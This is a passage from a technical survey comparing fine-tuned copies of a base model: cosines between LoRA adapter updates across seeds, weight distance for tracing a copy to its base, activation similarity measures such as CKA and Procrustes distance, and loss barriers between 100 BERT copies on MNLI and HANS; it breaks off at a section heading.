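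The exact false-positive rates are uncertain because they come from only four clean slides and at most two seeds per set of patches. But the mismatch between distance and function does not depend on small differences. The second row's drop in errors occurred on all four slides and again with a second seed.

### Why do some seeds agree more than others?

In Moutselos and Maglogiannis's work, the updates from two seeds have a relative distance of 1.08 to 1.10, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.4 if the updates are equal in size. They call the updates nearly orthogonal, but this cosine is well above the 0.026 of the brain-encoding adapters. Watanabe and colleagues found a similar cosine, 0.424, between seeds of adapters for small image classifiers. Balter and colleagues, who trained adapters to multiply numbers by particular methods, found values between these and the brain-encoding adapters'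 0.026.

| Study | Model | Rank | Length of training | Cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* | Multimodal, 30 billion parameters | 16 | 1,429 steps | 0.026 |
| Balter and colleagues | Multimodal, 235 billion | Training service's default | Until validation loss stopped improving | 0.148 |
| Balter and colleagues | Multimodal, 30 billion | Training service's default | Until validation loss stopped improving | 0.255 |
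| Moutselos and Maglogiannis | Image generator | 16 | 1,000 steps | about 0.4, from the distance |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Image classifiers with 12 attention blocks | 16 | 4 to 76 passes through the data | 0.424 |

Rank cannot explain the gap between 0.026 and 0.424, because it was 16 in both cases. Training length alone does not explain it either. The brain-encoding runs took more steps than the microscope-image runs and used a learning rate 60 times as high, and their updates agreed far less.

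The starting values of A explain why all these cosines are below 1. At the start of training, B is zero and its gradient is GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix. The first update is therefore proportional to GAᵀA. Even if two runs have the same G, each keeps only the r input directions in its own A. For independent random A matrices, the expected cosine is about r/d, where d is the number of input coordinates. In Watanabe and colleagues' classifiers, that is 16/768, or about 0.02.

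An observed value of 0.424 is 20 times higher, so the A matrices must have moved a long way from their random starting values, towards directions that were useful in both runs. In the brain-encoding model, the team reports that A changed little during training. This contrast suggests reading the cosine as a measure of how much two updates share. If each update consists of a common part and a separate random part, and the random parts are orthogonal and equal in size, the cosine is the common part's share of each update's squared size. On that reading, training determined about 42% of an update in one study and 3% in the other, and the seed determined the rest.

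It is still unclear why A moved further in some studies than in others. The scale of its starting values, the optimiser and the task could all contribute, but the models differ in too many ways to separate these factors by comparing studies. A direct test would train pairs of seeds in one model and change only the starting scale of A. As a check, freezing A should lower the cosine to about r/d.

Because of this variation, no fixed cosine value can count as high or low. In the 30-billion-parameter model, Balter and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.106 between adapters for different multiplication methods. Two adapters for the same method reached only 0.255, so 0.106 should be compared with 0.255 rather than with 1. The methods still look different, but less so than 0.106 alone would suggest.

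### What an adapter has read

Small cosines can still carry information. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and questions about it, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base. The cosine between two adapters averaged 0.0066, and no pair exceeded 0.013. The average was still nearly four times the 0.0018 that r/d predicts, which again suggests that the A matrices drifted towards shared directions.

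The small differences between pairs followed the subject matter. Of an adapter's six nearest neighbours in weight space, 71% came from the same field, such as law or biology, compared with 16% by chance. Across all pairs, the distance between adapters had a rank correlation of 0.242 with the difference in meaning between their articles, as measured by a separate text model. This relationship is weak for individual pairs, and it fell just short of the 0.25 threshold the team had set in advance. Three other models that the team trained passed that threshold.

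To find out which part of the training data the distances reflect, Pulici and colleagues also trained adapters on one article's questions combined with another article's text. The distances correlated with the text at 0.217, but hardly with the questions, at 0.033. These adapters also did better than the base model on fill-in-the-blank items about the article that supplied their text, but not on items about the article that supplied their questions.

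So the weights record what an adapter was trained on, and they might also help find a useful adapter. For each of 30 further articles, the team compared the adapter trained on that article with a bank of 120 others, then tested the nearest one on the article's facts without the article in the prompt.

| Adapter applied | Recall of the article's facts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.422 |
| Random adapter from the bank | 0.415 |
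| Nearest adapter in weight space | 0.435 |
| The article's own adapter | 0.507 |

The nearest adapter came from the right field for 26 of the 30 articles, where random choice would average five. But its recall was only 0.020 higher than a random adapter's, with a 95% interval from −0.038 to 0.075. With 30 articles, the experiment could have missed a real advantage up to four-fifths as large as the one the article's own adapter had over a random one, so it is weak evidence that proximity is useless. It does show that sorting adapters by field, which worked well with weight distance, is easier than finding one that knows a particular fact.

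### Tracing a copy to its base

Weight distance is most reliable for identifying which base a model came from. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights by a small amount relative to their size, so a copy stays close to its base, while separately pretrained models end up about as far apart as unrelated lists of numbers. In the earlier example of a base with size 100 and updates of size 3, a copy lies 3 from its own base and would lie about 141 from an unrelated model of the same size. With a gap that wide, an investigator is unlikely to misidentify the base, even without knowing anything about how the developer trained the copy.

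Here, fine-tuned models share a base only if they start from the same trained network, and using the same recipe, or even the same seed, is not enough. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same seed, its weights ended almost as far from the original's as those of a run with a new seed. The prompts refused by fine-tuned copies of the repeat and of the original also overlapped barely more than if the seeds had differed. The repeat therefore counts as a different base by both its weights and its behaviour.

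With many models, an investigator can use the distances between them to build a family tree. Suppose copies A and B each lie 15 from their base, in orthogonal directions. They are then 21.2 apart, so each is closer to the base than to the other. If a developer then trains A further to produce C, and this adds an orthogonal update of size 5, C lies 5 from A, 15.8 from the base and 21.8 from B. Connecting all four models with the smallest total distance, with the base as the root, puts A and B under the base and C under A.

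Distance is the same in both directions, however, so it doesn't show whether A or C came first. If the investigator knows the base, C's greater distance from it suggests that C came later, but a later model whose training partly undid A's update would be closer to the base than A. A merged model also doesn't fit in a family tree, because it has no single parent. The average of A and B, for example, lies 10.6 from each of A, B and the base.

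Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its hidden units, which makes the distance to the true base large without changing the model's outputs. Subtracting one set of weights from the other is therefore better for confirming a shared origin than for ruling one out. An investigator can account for reordering by matching up the units before subtracting, or by comparing quantities that don't depend on order, such as singular values.

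Adapters offer a different clue, because they tend to work only on the base model they were trained on. Watanabe and colleagues trained adapters for eight image-recognition tasks on seven classifiers with the same architecture but different pretraining. For each task, they added the seven adapters together and applied the sum to every classifier.

| Applied to each classifier | Average accuracy |
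|---|---|
| No adapter | 59.85% |
| Its own adapter | 90.34% |
| Sum of all seven adapters | 90.06% |
| Sum of the other six adapters | 59.91% |

Each classifier responded to the sum almost as if its own adapter were the only one in it. An investigator with an adapter file of unknown origin could therefore try it on several candidate bases and see which one improves. This test would not always identify a single base. When Watanabe and colleagues trained one adapter on all seven classifiers together, it worked on all of them, with an average accuracy of 89.34%.

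In the classifier study, the updates for different classifiers had an average absolute cosine of 0.0013 and almost no effect on one another's base. The updates in the brain-encoding study were also nearly orthogonal, but they had almost the same effect on one base. A cosine near zero therefore cannot show whether two adapters do the same job.

All of these methods require the weights, which many companies keep private, but researchers can sometimes compare behaviour profiles instead. Chang and colleagues used profiles over 3,211 harmful prompts to match every fine-tuned model from 75 pretraining runs to the other copy from its own run. A random set of 50 prompts was enough 98% of the time. Copies that developers had tuned for different jobs could be harder to match.

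## Do the copies represent inputs in the same way?

The brain-encoding adapters had nearly orthogonal updates, yet they shifted the activations at layer 32 in almost the same direction. Activations show what the weights do to real inputs, so they are closer to behaviour than the weights are. They are also harder to compare, because an investigator has to choose the inputs, the layer and the measure, and each choice can change the result.

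### Collecting activations on shared inputs

The investigator gives both copies the same n inputs and records the activations at one layer. A language model produces a list of activations for every token, so the investigator has to reduce the lists for each input to one. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) uses the list for the last token of the prompt, while *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) averages the lists over all the tokens. Either method produces one table for each copy, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit (a position in the list of activations).

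Most measures first subtract the mean of each column. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to a copy's activations on every input, this step removes that vector, even though it could easily affect the copy's replies. The column means are therefore worth comparing separately.

### CKA and Procrustes distance

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), by Kornblith and colleagues, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear form is

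CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from listing, for each copy, how similar the activations for every two inputs are, and then taking the cosine between the two lists. CKA is 1 if the lists are proportional. It is 0 if no unit in one copy varies with any unit in the other.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance treats each table as a cloud of n points. It rotates or reflects one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared gaps that remain:

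d(X, Y) = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the investigator first scales each cloud to a total size of 1, d lies between 0 and 2.

For example, one copy might have two uncorrelated units, each with variance 1, and the second copy might be identical except that its first unit's values are ten times as large. CKA is then 101/(√2 × √10,001), or 0.71, and the scaled Procrustes distance is 0.45. If both units' values were ten times as large, CKA would be 1 and the distance would be 0.

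### Similarity analysis, neighbours and stitching

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each copy and correlates the two sets of distances. Wu and Khosla use a rank correlation, so only the order of the distances matters. Nearest-neighbour overlap keeps even less information. For each input, it finds the k inputs with the closest activations in each copy and calculates the share that appear in both sets. Usama and Chang set k to 5.

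Stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. Researchers run an input through the first layers of one model, pass the result through a small trained connecting layer, and feed it into the later layers of the other model. If the combined model still does the task, the first model's activations contain enough information for the second model's later layers to do it. Usama and Chang cite experiments in which stitching worked at early and middle layers but failed at late ones.

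Methods for comparing the copies' activations differ mainly in which differences they ignore. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each copy, along which the activations correlate most strongly.

| Measure | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, and one scale factor for all activations |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | Rotation and reflection, and overall scale if the investigator normalises first |
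| CCA | Any invertible linear map |
| RSA with rank correlation | Any change that leaves the distances in the same order |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that leaves each input with the same neighbours |
| Stitching | Any difference the connecting layer can undo |

CKA ignores rotation, which is sensible when comparing separately pretrained models because their units come in unrelated orders. When comparing two copies of one base, ignoring rotation loses information. If a developer swapped two units' activations in one copy and left the later layers alone, the copy's answers would probably get worse, but the CKA between that layer's activations before and after the swap would be 1.

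A measure that ignores every invertible linear map is a problem even when comparing unrelated models. Klabunde and colleagues relay the objection that, if there are more units than inputs, such a measure treats any two full-rank tables of activations as equivalent. For a layer with 4,096 units, it could find a difference only with more than 4,096 inputs.

### Why copies of one base score close to 1

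Most of a copy's activations come from its base. Suppose the inherited part varies along one direction with variance 100, and each copy adds its own component with variance 1 in another direction. The two added components are unrelated. Then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999

If the two copies had added exactly the same component, CKA would be 1, so the full range from changes with nothing in common to identical changes fits into the last ten-thousandth of the scale. Procrustes distance saturates less because it does not square the variances. In this example it is 0.02, or 1% of its range, while CKA is only 0.01% of its range below 1.

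Similarity scores can approach their maximum even when models don't share a base. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, CKA between separately trained image classifiers approached 1 as the networks got wider, and it did so at smaller widths for early layers than for later ones.

The remedy for two copies is to subtract the base model's activations X₀ on the same inputs, then compare X − X₀ with Y − X₀. In the example, this leaves only the two unrelated components, and CKA falls from 0.9999 to 0. CKA would still be 1 if both copies had changed identically. The brain-encoding study used this kind of subtraction.

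Subtraction works only if each unit in the copy corresponds to the same unit in the base. This is usually true of fine-tuned copies, because they keep the base's order of units. An investigator can check by fitting each copy to the base with and without a rotation. If the rotation hardly improves the fit, the units still correspond.

CKA ignores scale, so a large change and a negligible one score 1 when compared if they have the same pattern. The investigator should therefore report the sizes of the changes as well. Small changes may also be mostly noise from the seed, so a comparison of training data again needs repeat runs with new seeds to establish the noise floor.

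### Scoring the measures against what models can do

Researchers had argued about these measures mostly from intuition until Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed a test in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a model can do and insensitive to those that don't. They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and three versions of CCA. Of the three CCA versions, PWCCA did best. It gives more weight to the directions that matter more in the activations.

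The first of two simple checks on BERT compared models that differed only in their pretraining seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so the seed affected the distance more than depth did. This was less of a problem with CKA and Procrustes distance.

CKA failed the second check. Ding and colleagues gradually deleted directions from the last layer's activations, starting with those along which the activations varied least. At each stage they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the activations whether a film review was positive. They tested how much they could delete before a measure showed a larger difference than a new seed would produce.

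| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would score 50%. CKA does poorly because its formula gives little weight to low-variance directions. If two directions have variances of 100 and 1, deleting the smaller one still leaves CKA at 0.99995.

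For the main benchmark, Ding and colleagues took the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference. For every other representation, they measured its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, then computed the rank correlation between the two. The table gives their results for language models.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
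| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for positive reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Probe for positive reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed only | Misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
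| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The fourth row is the same-base case, with 100 copies of one BERT model fine-tuned with different seeds to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share their words without one implying the other. The distances contained some information about how a copy would handle these pairs, even though Ding and colleagues recorded activations only on the ordinary sentences.

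CKA did worst of the three in this row, as expected if it saturates. Even the best correlation, 0.568, leaves most of the variation in the ranking unexplained. The test also uses only distances from the most accurate copy and differences in total accuracy, so it doesn't consider which sentences each copy gets wrong.

None of the measures worked well in the last two rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little there, or that it is harder to account for both kinds of seed at once. Image classifiers with different training seeds also gave weak correlations, 0.060 for Procrustes distance and 0.041 for CKA on distorted pictures.

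A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), widened the comparison to 24 measures and six tests across language, vision and graph models. It is meant to help researchers choose a measure for a particular domain or architecture. It does not test how preprocessing affects the scores, so it does not show how much subtracting a base model's activations would improve the measures.

### A few inputs can decide the score

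CKA squares large values, which gives outliers a lot of influence. If a single unit with variance 1 has identical activations in both copies on 100 inputs, CKA is 1. If the second copy's activation for one input then moves from the average to 100 standard deviations away, CKA drops to 0.01, although the other 99 activations have not changed.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports the same effect on synthetic and real data. Large disturbances to 2% of the points made CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbours fall almost to zero. The paper proposes comparing the order of distances instead of their size. A point then gets no extra weight for being very far away, and how much outliers can distort the score depends only on the proportion of outliers.

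An outlier that both copies share instead inflates CKA. If the same input lies 100 standard deviations out in each copy, and the copies' representations of the other 99 inputs have nothing in common, CKA is 0.98. This is the more likely problem for two copies of one base, because they can inherit the base's outliers. Subtracting the base activations helps too, provided fine-tuning left the outlier roughly where it was.

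CKA is also biased upward when there are few inputs relative to units. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with n inputs and p units, it is about p/(n + p). With 4,096 units, that is 0.95 for 200 inputs and 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have units, so the bias is usually smaller, but not zero. Murphy and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024.

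With image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable at 10,000 pictures, while a version that focuses on nearby points needed 30,000. Local measures like this one depend more on the choice of pictures. As with measures of behaviour, the score holds only for the kind of input tested. Similarity among the inputs can also raise the score on its own, and Usama and Chang cite a method that adjusts for this.

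### Similar activations, different answers

Usama and Chang asked whether models with similar activations also reason alike. Their main comparison covers 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. Average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved, so activations were more alike on the problems most models failed. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

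Pairs of models also had more similar activations when they gave different answers (CKA of 0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). This comparison is less reliable, because the groups differed in size and CKA tends to be higher with fewer inputs. For the five problems that every model solved, CKA was 0.912, which the authors attribute partly to the small sample.

Similarity also depended on depth. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another would answer correctly with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, so the models seem to make little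 use of the information they share.

The most useful control was a set of models with random weights. Their average CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. A high CKA can evidently come from the architecture alone.

These results are from models of different families, and "reasoning" here means getting the answer right, not the steps that led to it. Two copies of one base inherit the same late layers, so their activations may diverge much less after the decision point. Still, the study shows that an investigator can't infer from a CKA of 0.9 that two models give the same answers.

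Wu and Khosla found a similar gap between broad and fine structure in 16 other models. The rank correlation between two models' distances averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of inputs, but only about 0.10 over pairs in which one input was among the nearest 0.5% to the other. Part of this drop is expected, because close pairs span a narrow range of distances and a little noise can reorder them. Still, two models can both place sport far from cookery but differ in which recipes they place closest together.

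They also altered the sentences for only one of the two models. Changing "nobody" to "a person" lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom hardly lowered it, so a high score on such sentences is weak evidence that the two models distinguish "the president advised the doctor" from the reverse.

Sometimes a difference in activations accompanies a difference in skill that cruder measures miss. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained four small models on the same text after different preparation. Their final perplexities, which measure how well a model predicts text, were all between 11.07 and 11.18. The model first trained on formal logic was less similar in its middle layers, by CKA, to the model with no preparation. It averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, against 77.3% for the unprepared model. Since the four models began language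 training from different weights, the result is only suggestive for copies of one base.

### Close probabilities, distant representations

Theory explains why outputs and activations can come apart. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the list of final activations for input x, g(y) is the list of output weights for token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Most language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and token, their final activations differ at most by an invertible linear map. The result requires that the activations and the output weights each vary along every available direction.

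Two models can give almost equal probabilities and still represent an input differently. Suppose both are 99.98% sure that a picture shows a cat. One gives "dog" 0.019% and "chair" 0.001%, and the other swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0005 nats, because KL weights each difference in log probability by the probability itself, which is tiny for "dog" and "chair". But the first model places the picture much nearer to dogs than to chairs, and the second does the reverse.

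Nielsen and colleagues proved this by building pairs of models whose labels are arranged differently, then lengthening the output weights, which makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models' outputs fell from 0.887 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between their activations, after the best linear match, stayed at about 0.001.

Their example from real training is weaker. Two image classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between them was 1.13, which is not small, so the pair shows that models can perform about equally well and still represent inputs differently, but not that this can happen when their output probabilities are nearly equal.

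To bound how much representations can differ, Nielsen and colleagues replace KL with a distance based on how log probabilities vary, in which unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between representations (where 0 is a perfect match) is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0001 for a layer with 4,096 units. Even the image classifiers, which had two units and therefore a threshold of 0.25, were at a distance of 1.55.

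Many copies are in a more favourable position than the theorem assumes. If fine-tuning leaves the output weights unchanged, as it does when a developer trains adapters only in earlier layers, both copies have the same g, and

ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

for any token y and a fixed reference token y₀. Equal probabilities for all tokens then force the final activations to be equal, with no linear map in between. The proof's rearranged labels are impossible here. The cat example is not, so two such copies can still differ in ways that affect only very unlikely tokens. Nor does the equation constrain any earlier layer.

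### The same function through different hidden layers

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses hidden layers in a simple case, a network that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. Its hidden activations are W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. The symmetry of LoRA factors applies here too, so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output.

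In the earlier example with two units, for instance, multiplying one unit's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weight on that unit by ten leaves the output unchanged, but CKA between the two versions is 0.71. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a different function with identical hidden activations and a CKA of 1.

Braun and colleagues worked out all the solutions that reach the lowest possible training error. In general, the hidden activations in these solutions can take almost any shape, which the researchers demonstrated by arranging them into a picture of an elephant. But among the solutions with the smallest total weights, the data fully determine how similar the hidden activations for different inputs are. The same is true of the solutions that best tolerate random noise in the weights, although the similarities can differ between the two groups.

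Requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights narrows down its hidden activations, because rescaled solutions are more sensitive to that noise. In the example, suppose each unit originally passes on its own input and the output adds the two. Small random errors with variance σ² in every weight then produce an average squared output error of about 6σ², which rises to about 103σ² after the rescaling. Requiring tolerance of input noise or accuracy on new data does not narrow down the hidden activations in this way.

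The proofs cover two-layer linear networks, but Braun and colleagues also reshaped the hidden activations of a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They made its activations for 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted digit for any training image. So someone may be able to disguise a copy's activations without changing its answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning is much less likely to produce anything so extreme. The theory describes which solutions exist but doesn't predict which ones training will reach. Two copies start with the same hidden activations, and moving to a rescaled solution would take large, coordinated changes in neighbouring layers that would not lower the training loss. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step, works against such changes. Smaller differences in the hidden layers are plausible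 wherever they barely affect the loss. The results for the brain-encoding adapters are consistent with this, since their effects on activations were far less similar in early layers than in the layer used for the predictions.

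## Do the copies share a loss basin and the same internal features?

Two copies can have similar activations and still solve a task in different ways. To look for such differences, researchers can move step by step from one copy's weights to the other's and check whether the models in between still work. They can also break the activations into features, which are directions that each represent a concept, and identify which features fine-tuning changed.

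### The loss barrier

The models on the straight line between two copies have the weights

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

where λ runs from 0 to 1, and λ = 0.5 gives the average of the two. *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier, following earlier work by Frankle and colleagues, as

max over λ of L(θ_λ) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂))

The loss barrier between two copies is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights, minus the average of the copies' own losses. If the copies have losses of 0.50 and 0.54 and the worst model on the line has a loss of 0.80, the barrier is 0.28. Copies with a barrier near zero are linearly connected, and a loss basin is a region where the loss stays low along the straight line between any two models. The line has to be straight because a curved path of low loss can connect any two trained networks, as *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur,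 Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) points out.

Two networks can have a high barrier between them even if they compute the same function. In the earlier example of reordered hidden units, the weights (2, 5, 1, 3) and (5, 2, 3, 1) give the same output for every input. For an input of 1, both give 17, but the average of the weights, (3.5, 3.5, 2, 2), gives 14. If 17 is the right answer and the loss is the squared error, the barrier is 9. *BUMP* cites work from 2023 in which reordering one network's units to match the other's removed the barrier between separately trained networks.

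Copies of one base normally have their units in the same order and lie close together. Suppose two copies have equal losses and are a distance d apart, and the second derivative of the loss along the straight line between them never falls below −k. The loss barrier between them is then at most kd²/8, so halving the distance quarters this limit. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says a shared checkpoint matters for merging because it keeps the copies close together. If the line runs through a bowl-shaped region, the second derivative is positive and the average of the two copies has a lower loss than either copy.

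### Early results from image models

Neyshabur and colleagues took two copies of an image classifier pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned both on the same new task, such as reading chest X-rays or recognising sketches. They found no loss barrier on the straight line between the two copies' weights, and some models on that line did slightly better than both copies. Pairs of networks trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both started from the same random weights.

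Distance explains only part of why the pairs trained from scratch had a loss barrier and the fine-tuned pairs did not. On clip art, the fine-tuned pair ended 178 apart and the pair trained from scratch 822 apart. On chest X-rays the distances were much closer, at 200 and 255, but again only the pair trained from scratch had a barrier. Networks with no barrier between them can still have different activations. On the X-rays, CKA, which measures how similar activations are, was 0.82 between two fine-tuned networks in the first group of layers and 0.16 in the last.

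Two copies of a network can share a loss basin even if they split before pretraining ends. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments that split one training run into two siblings. The siblings end up linearly connected if the split comes late enough, which can still be quite early in training. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that sensitivity to small disturbances fades quickly. For late splits, though, the curvature of the loss varied more than the loss itself along the line between the siblings, so they may sit in different places within a region of almost uniform loss.

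### A hundred copies of BERT

The image results suggested that all copies of a pretrained model end up in one basin. The main counterexample became 100 copies of BERT from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned them from the same pretrained weights on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

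The copies looked almost interchangeable on MNLI's development set, which contains 9,815 new pairs of the same kind. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, which leads to the wrong conclusion that if the doctor visited the lawyer, the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

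HANS has five kinds of sentence pair for which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the copies' average accuracy across all five ranged from 5% to 55%. Passive sentences did not separate the copies, since none scored above 4% on them. When the shortcut gave the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%, so the copies differed mainly in how often they wrongly followed it. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss surface has many equally good low points and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance, but they did not examine the surface.

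Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) did so with the same copies in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They first compared the five copies that did best on these HANS pairs with the five that did worst, measuring the MNLI loss at every tenth of the way along the line between two copies. Copies within either group were well connected, but lines between the groups tended to cross a loss barrier.

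To sort all 100 copies, Juneja and colleagues needed a more sensitive measure, so they used the highest barrier on any part of the line, which they call the convexity gap. For example, if the losses at five evenly spaced points on a line are 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50, the ordinary barrier is zero because no point is worse than the ends. The convexity gap is 0.08, because the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.48 between the second and fourth points. They measured each barrier against a straight line between the losses at its two ends, so that a difference between the ends doesn't count as a barrier.

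Grouping the copies by convexity gap gave two basins.

| | Larger basin | Smaller basin |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 88 | 12 |
| Average accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on HANS pairs that defeat word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on those HANS pairs | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Copies in the smaller basin seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Copies in the larger one took account of grammar, but this led them into another shortcut, treating every complete clause inside a true sentence as true. Under this shortcut, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept. Copies that avoided this mistake tended to be in the smaller basin.

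The grouping used no HANS data, so I find it striking that the loss on ordinary MNLI sentences was enough to identify 12 copies that would do badly on unusual ones. MNLI accuracy also differed between the basins. The smaller basin's average was only half a point lower, but that is 2.5 of the larger basin's standard deviations. Most of the copies were in the larger basin, where HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points, so two linearly connected copies could easily differ by 20 points on HANS.

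Whether a barrier separates two copies also depends on the dataset used to measure the loss, so a claim that one exists is incomplete without the dataset's name. Along the line between the two groups of five, the MNLI loss rose, but the HANS loss showed no corresponding peak. Juneja and colleagues also found a curved path between two copies along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant but the HANS loss peaked.

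The same method gave weaker or different results on other tasks. Copies trained to spot duplicate questions again fell into two basins, but the two basins had similar average scores on a test with rearranged words, 0.436 and 0.424. Of 48 copies trained to judge grammar, one lay apart from the rest, and it did best on unfamiliar kinds of sentences.

More training would probably not have brought the copies into the same basin. Juneja and colleagues followed the duplicate-question copies through fine-tuning and found that those near the middle of a basin settled more firmly into it, while some near the boundary drifted towards the larger basin. By contrast, training the new classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the barriers between MNLI copies. The random starting classifier therefore seems to help send copies into different basins. It can't be the only cause,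 because the odd copy in the grammar task came from runs that apparently varied only the order of the examples.

### Where in the network do the BERT copies differ?

A barrier is a single number for a whole network, so it doesn't show which layers are responsible. To find them, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, stitched together layers from the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-overlap part of HANS. They joined the layers directly, without a trained connecting layer, because the copies' units were already in the same order.

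Joining two copies at an early layer barely reduced accuracy on MNLI, whichever groups they came from. Once more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first copy, joining a good copy to a bad one reduced accuracy a lot, while joining two copies from the same group still barely reduced it. Different starting classifiers alone can't explain the drop, because copies within a group also started with different classifiers.

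CKA on MNLI sentences separated the groups in the same late layers. Brown and colleagues write that CKA was higher between groups than within them, which by their definition would mean that copies from different groups were more alike than copies from the same group. The stitching results suggest they meant the reverse.

Brown and colleagues conclude that all the copies build similar features in the early layers and that each copy's strategy forms in the late layers. Their evidence comes only from the 20 of 100 copies with the most extreme HANS scores. They did not test whether stitching or CKA could have sorted the copies without those scores.

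| Comparison | What it revealed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI | A difference of half a point between the basins | The size of the difference on unusual sentences |
| Accuracy on HANS | Which shortcuts each copy used | Any shortcut the test's designers had not thought of |
| Convexity gap on MNLI | Two groups, without any HANS data | Large differences within the bigger group, and their place in the network |
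| Stitching and CKA on MNLI | The layers where the extreme copies differ | The 80 copies in between |

### From BERT to larger language models

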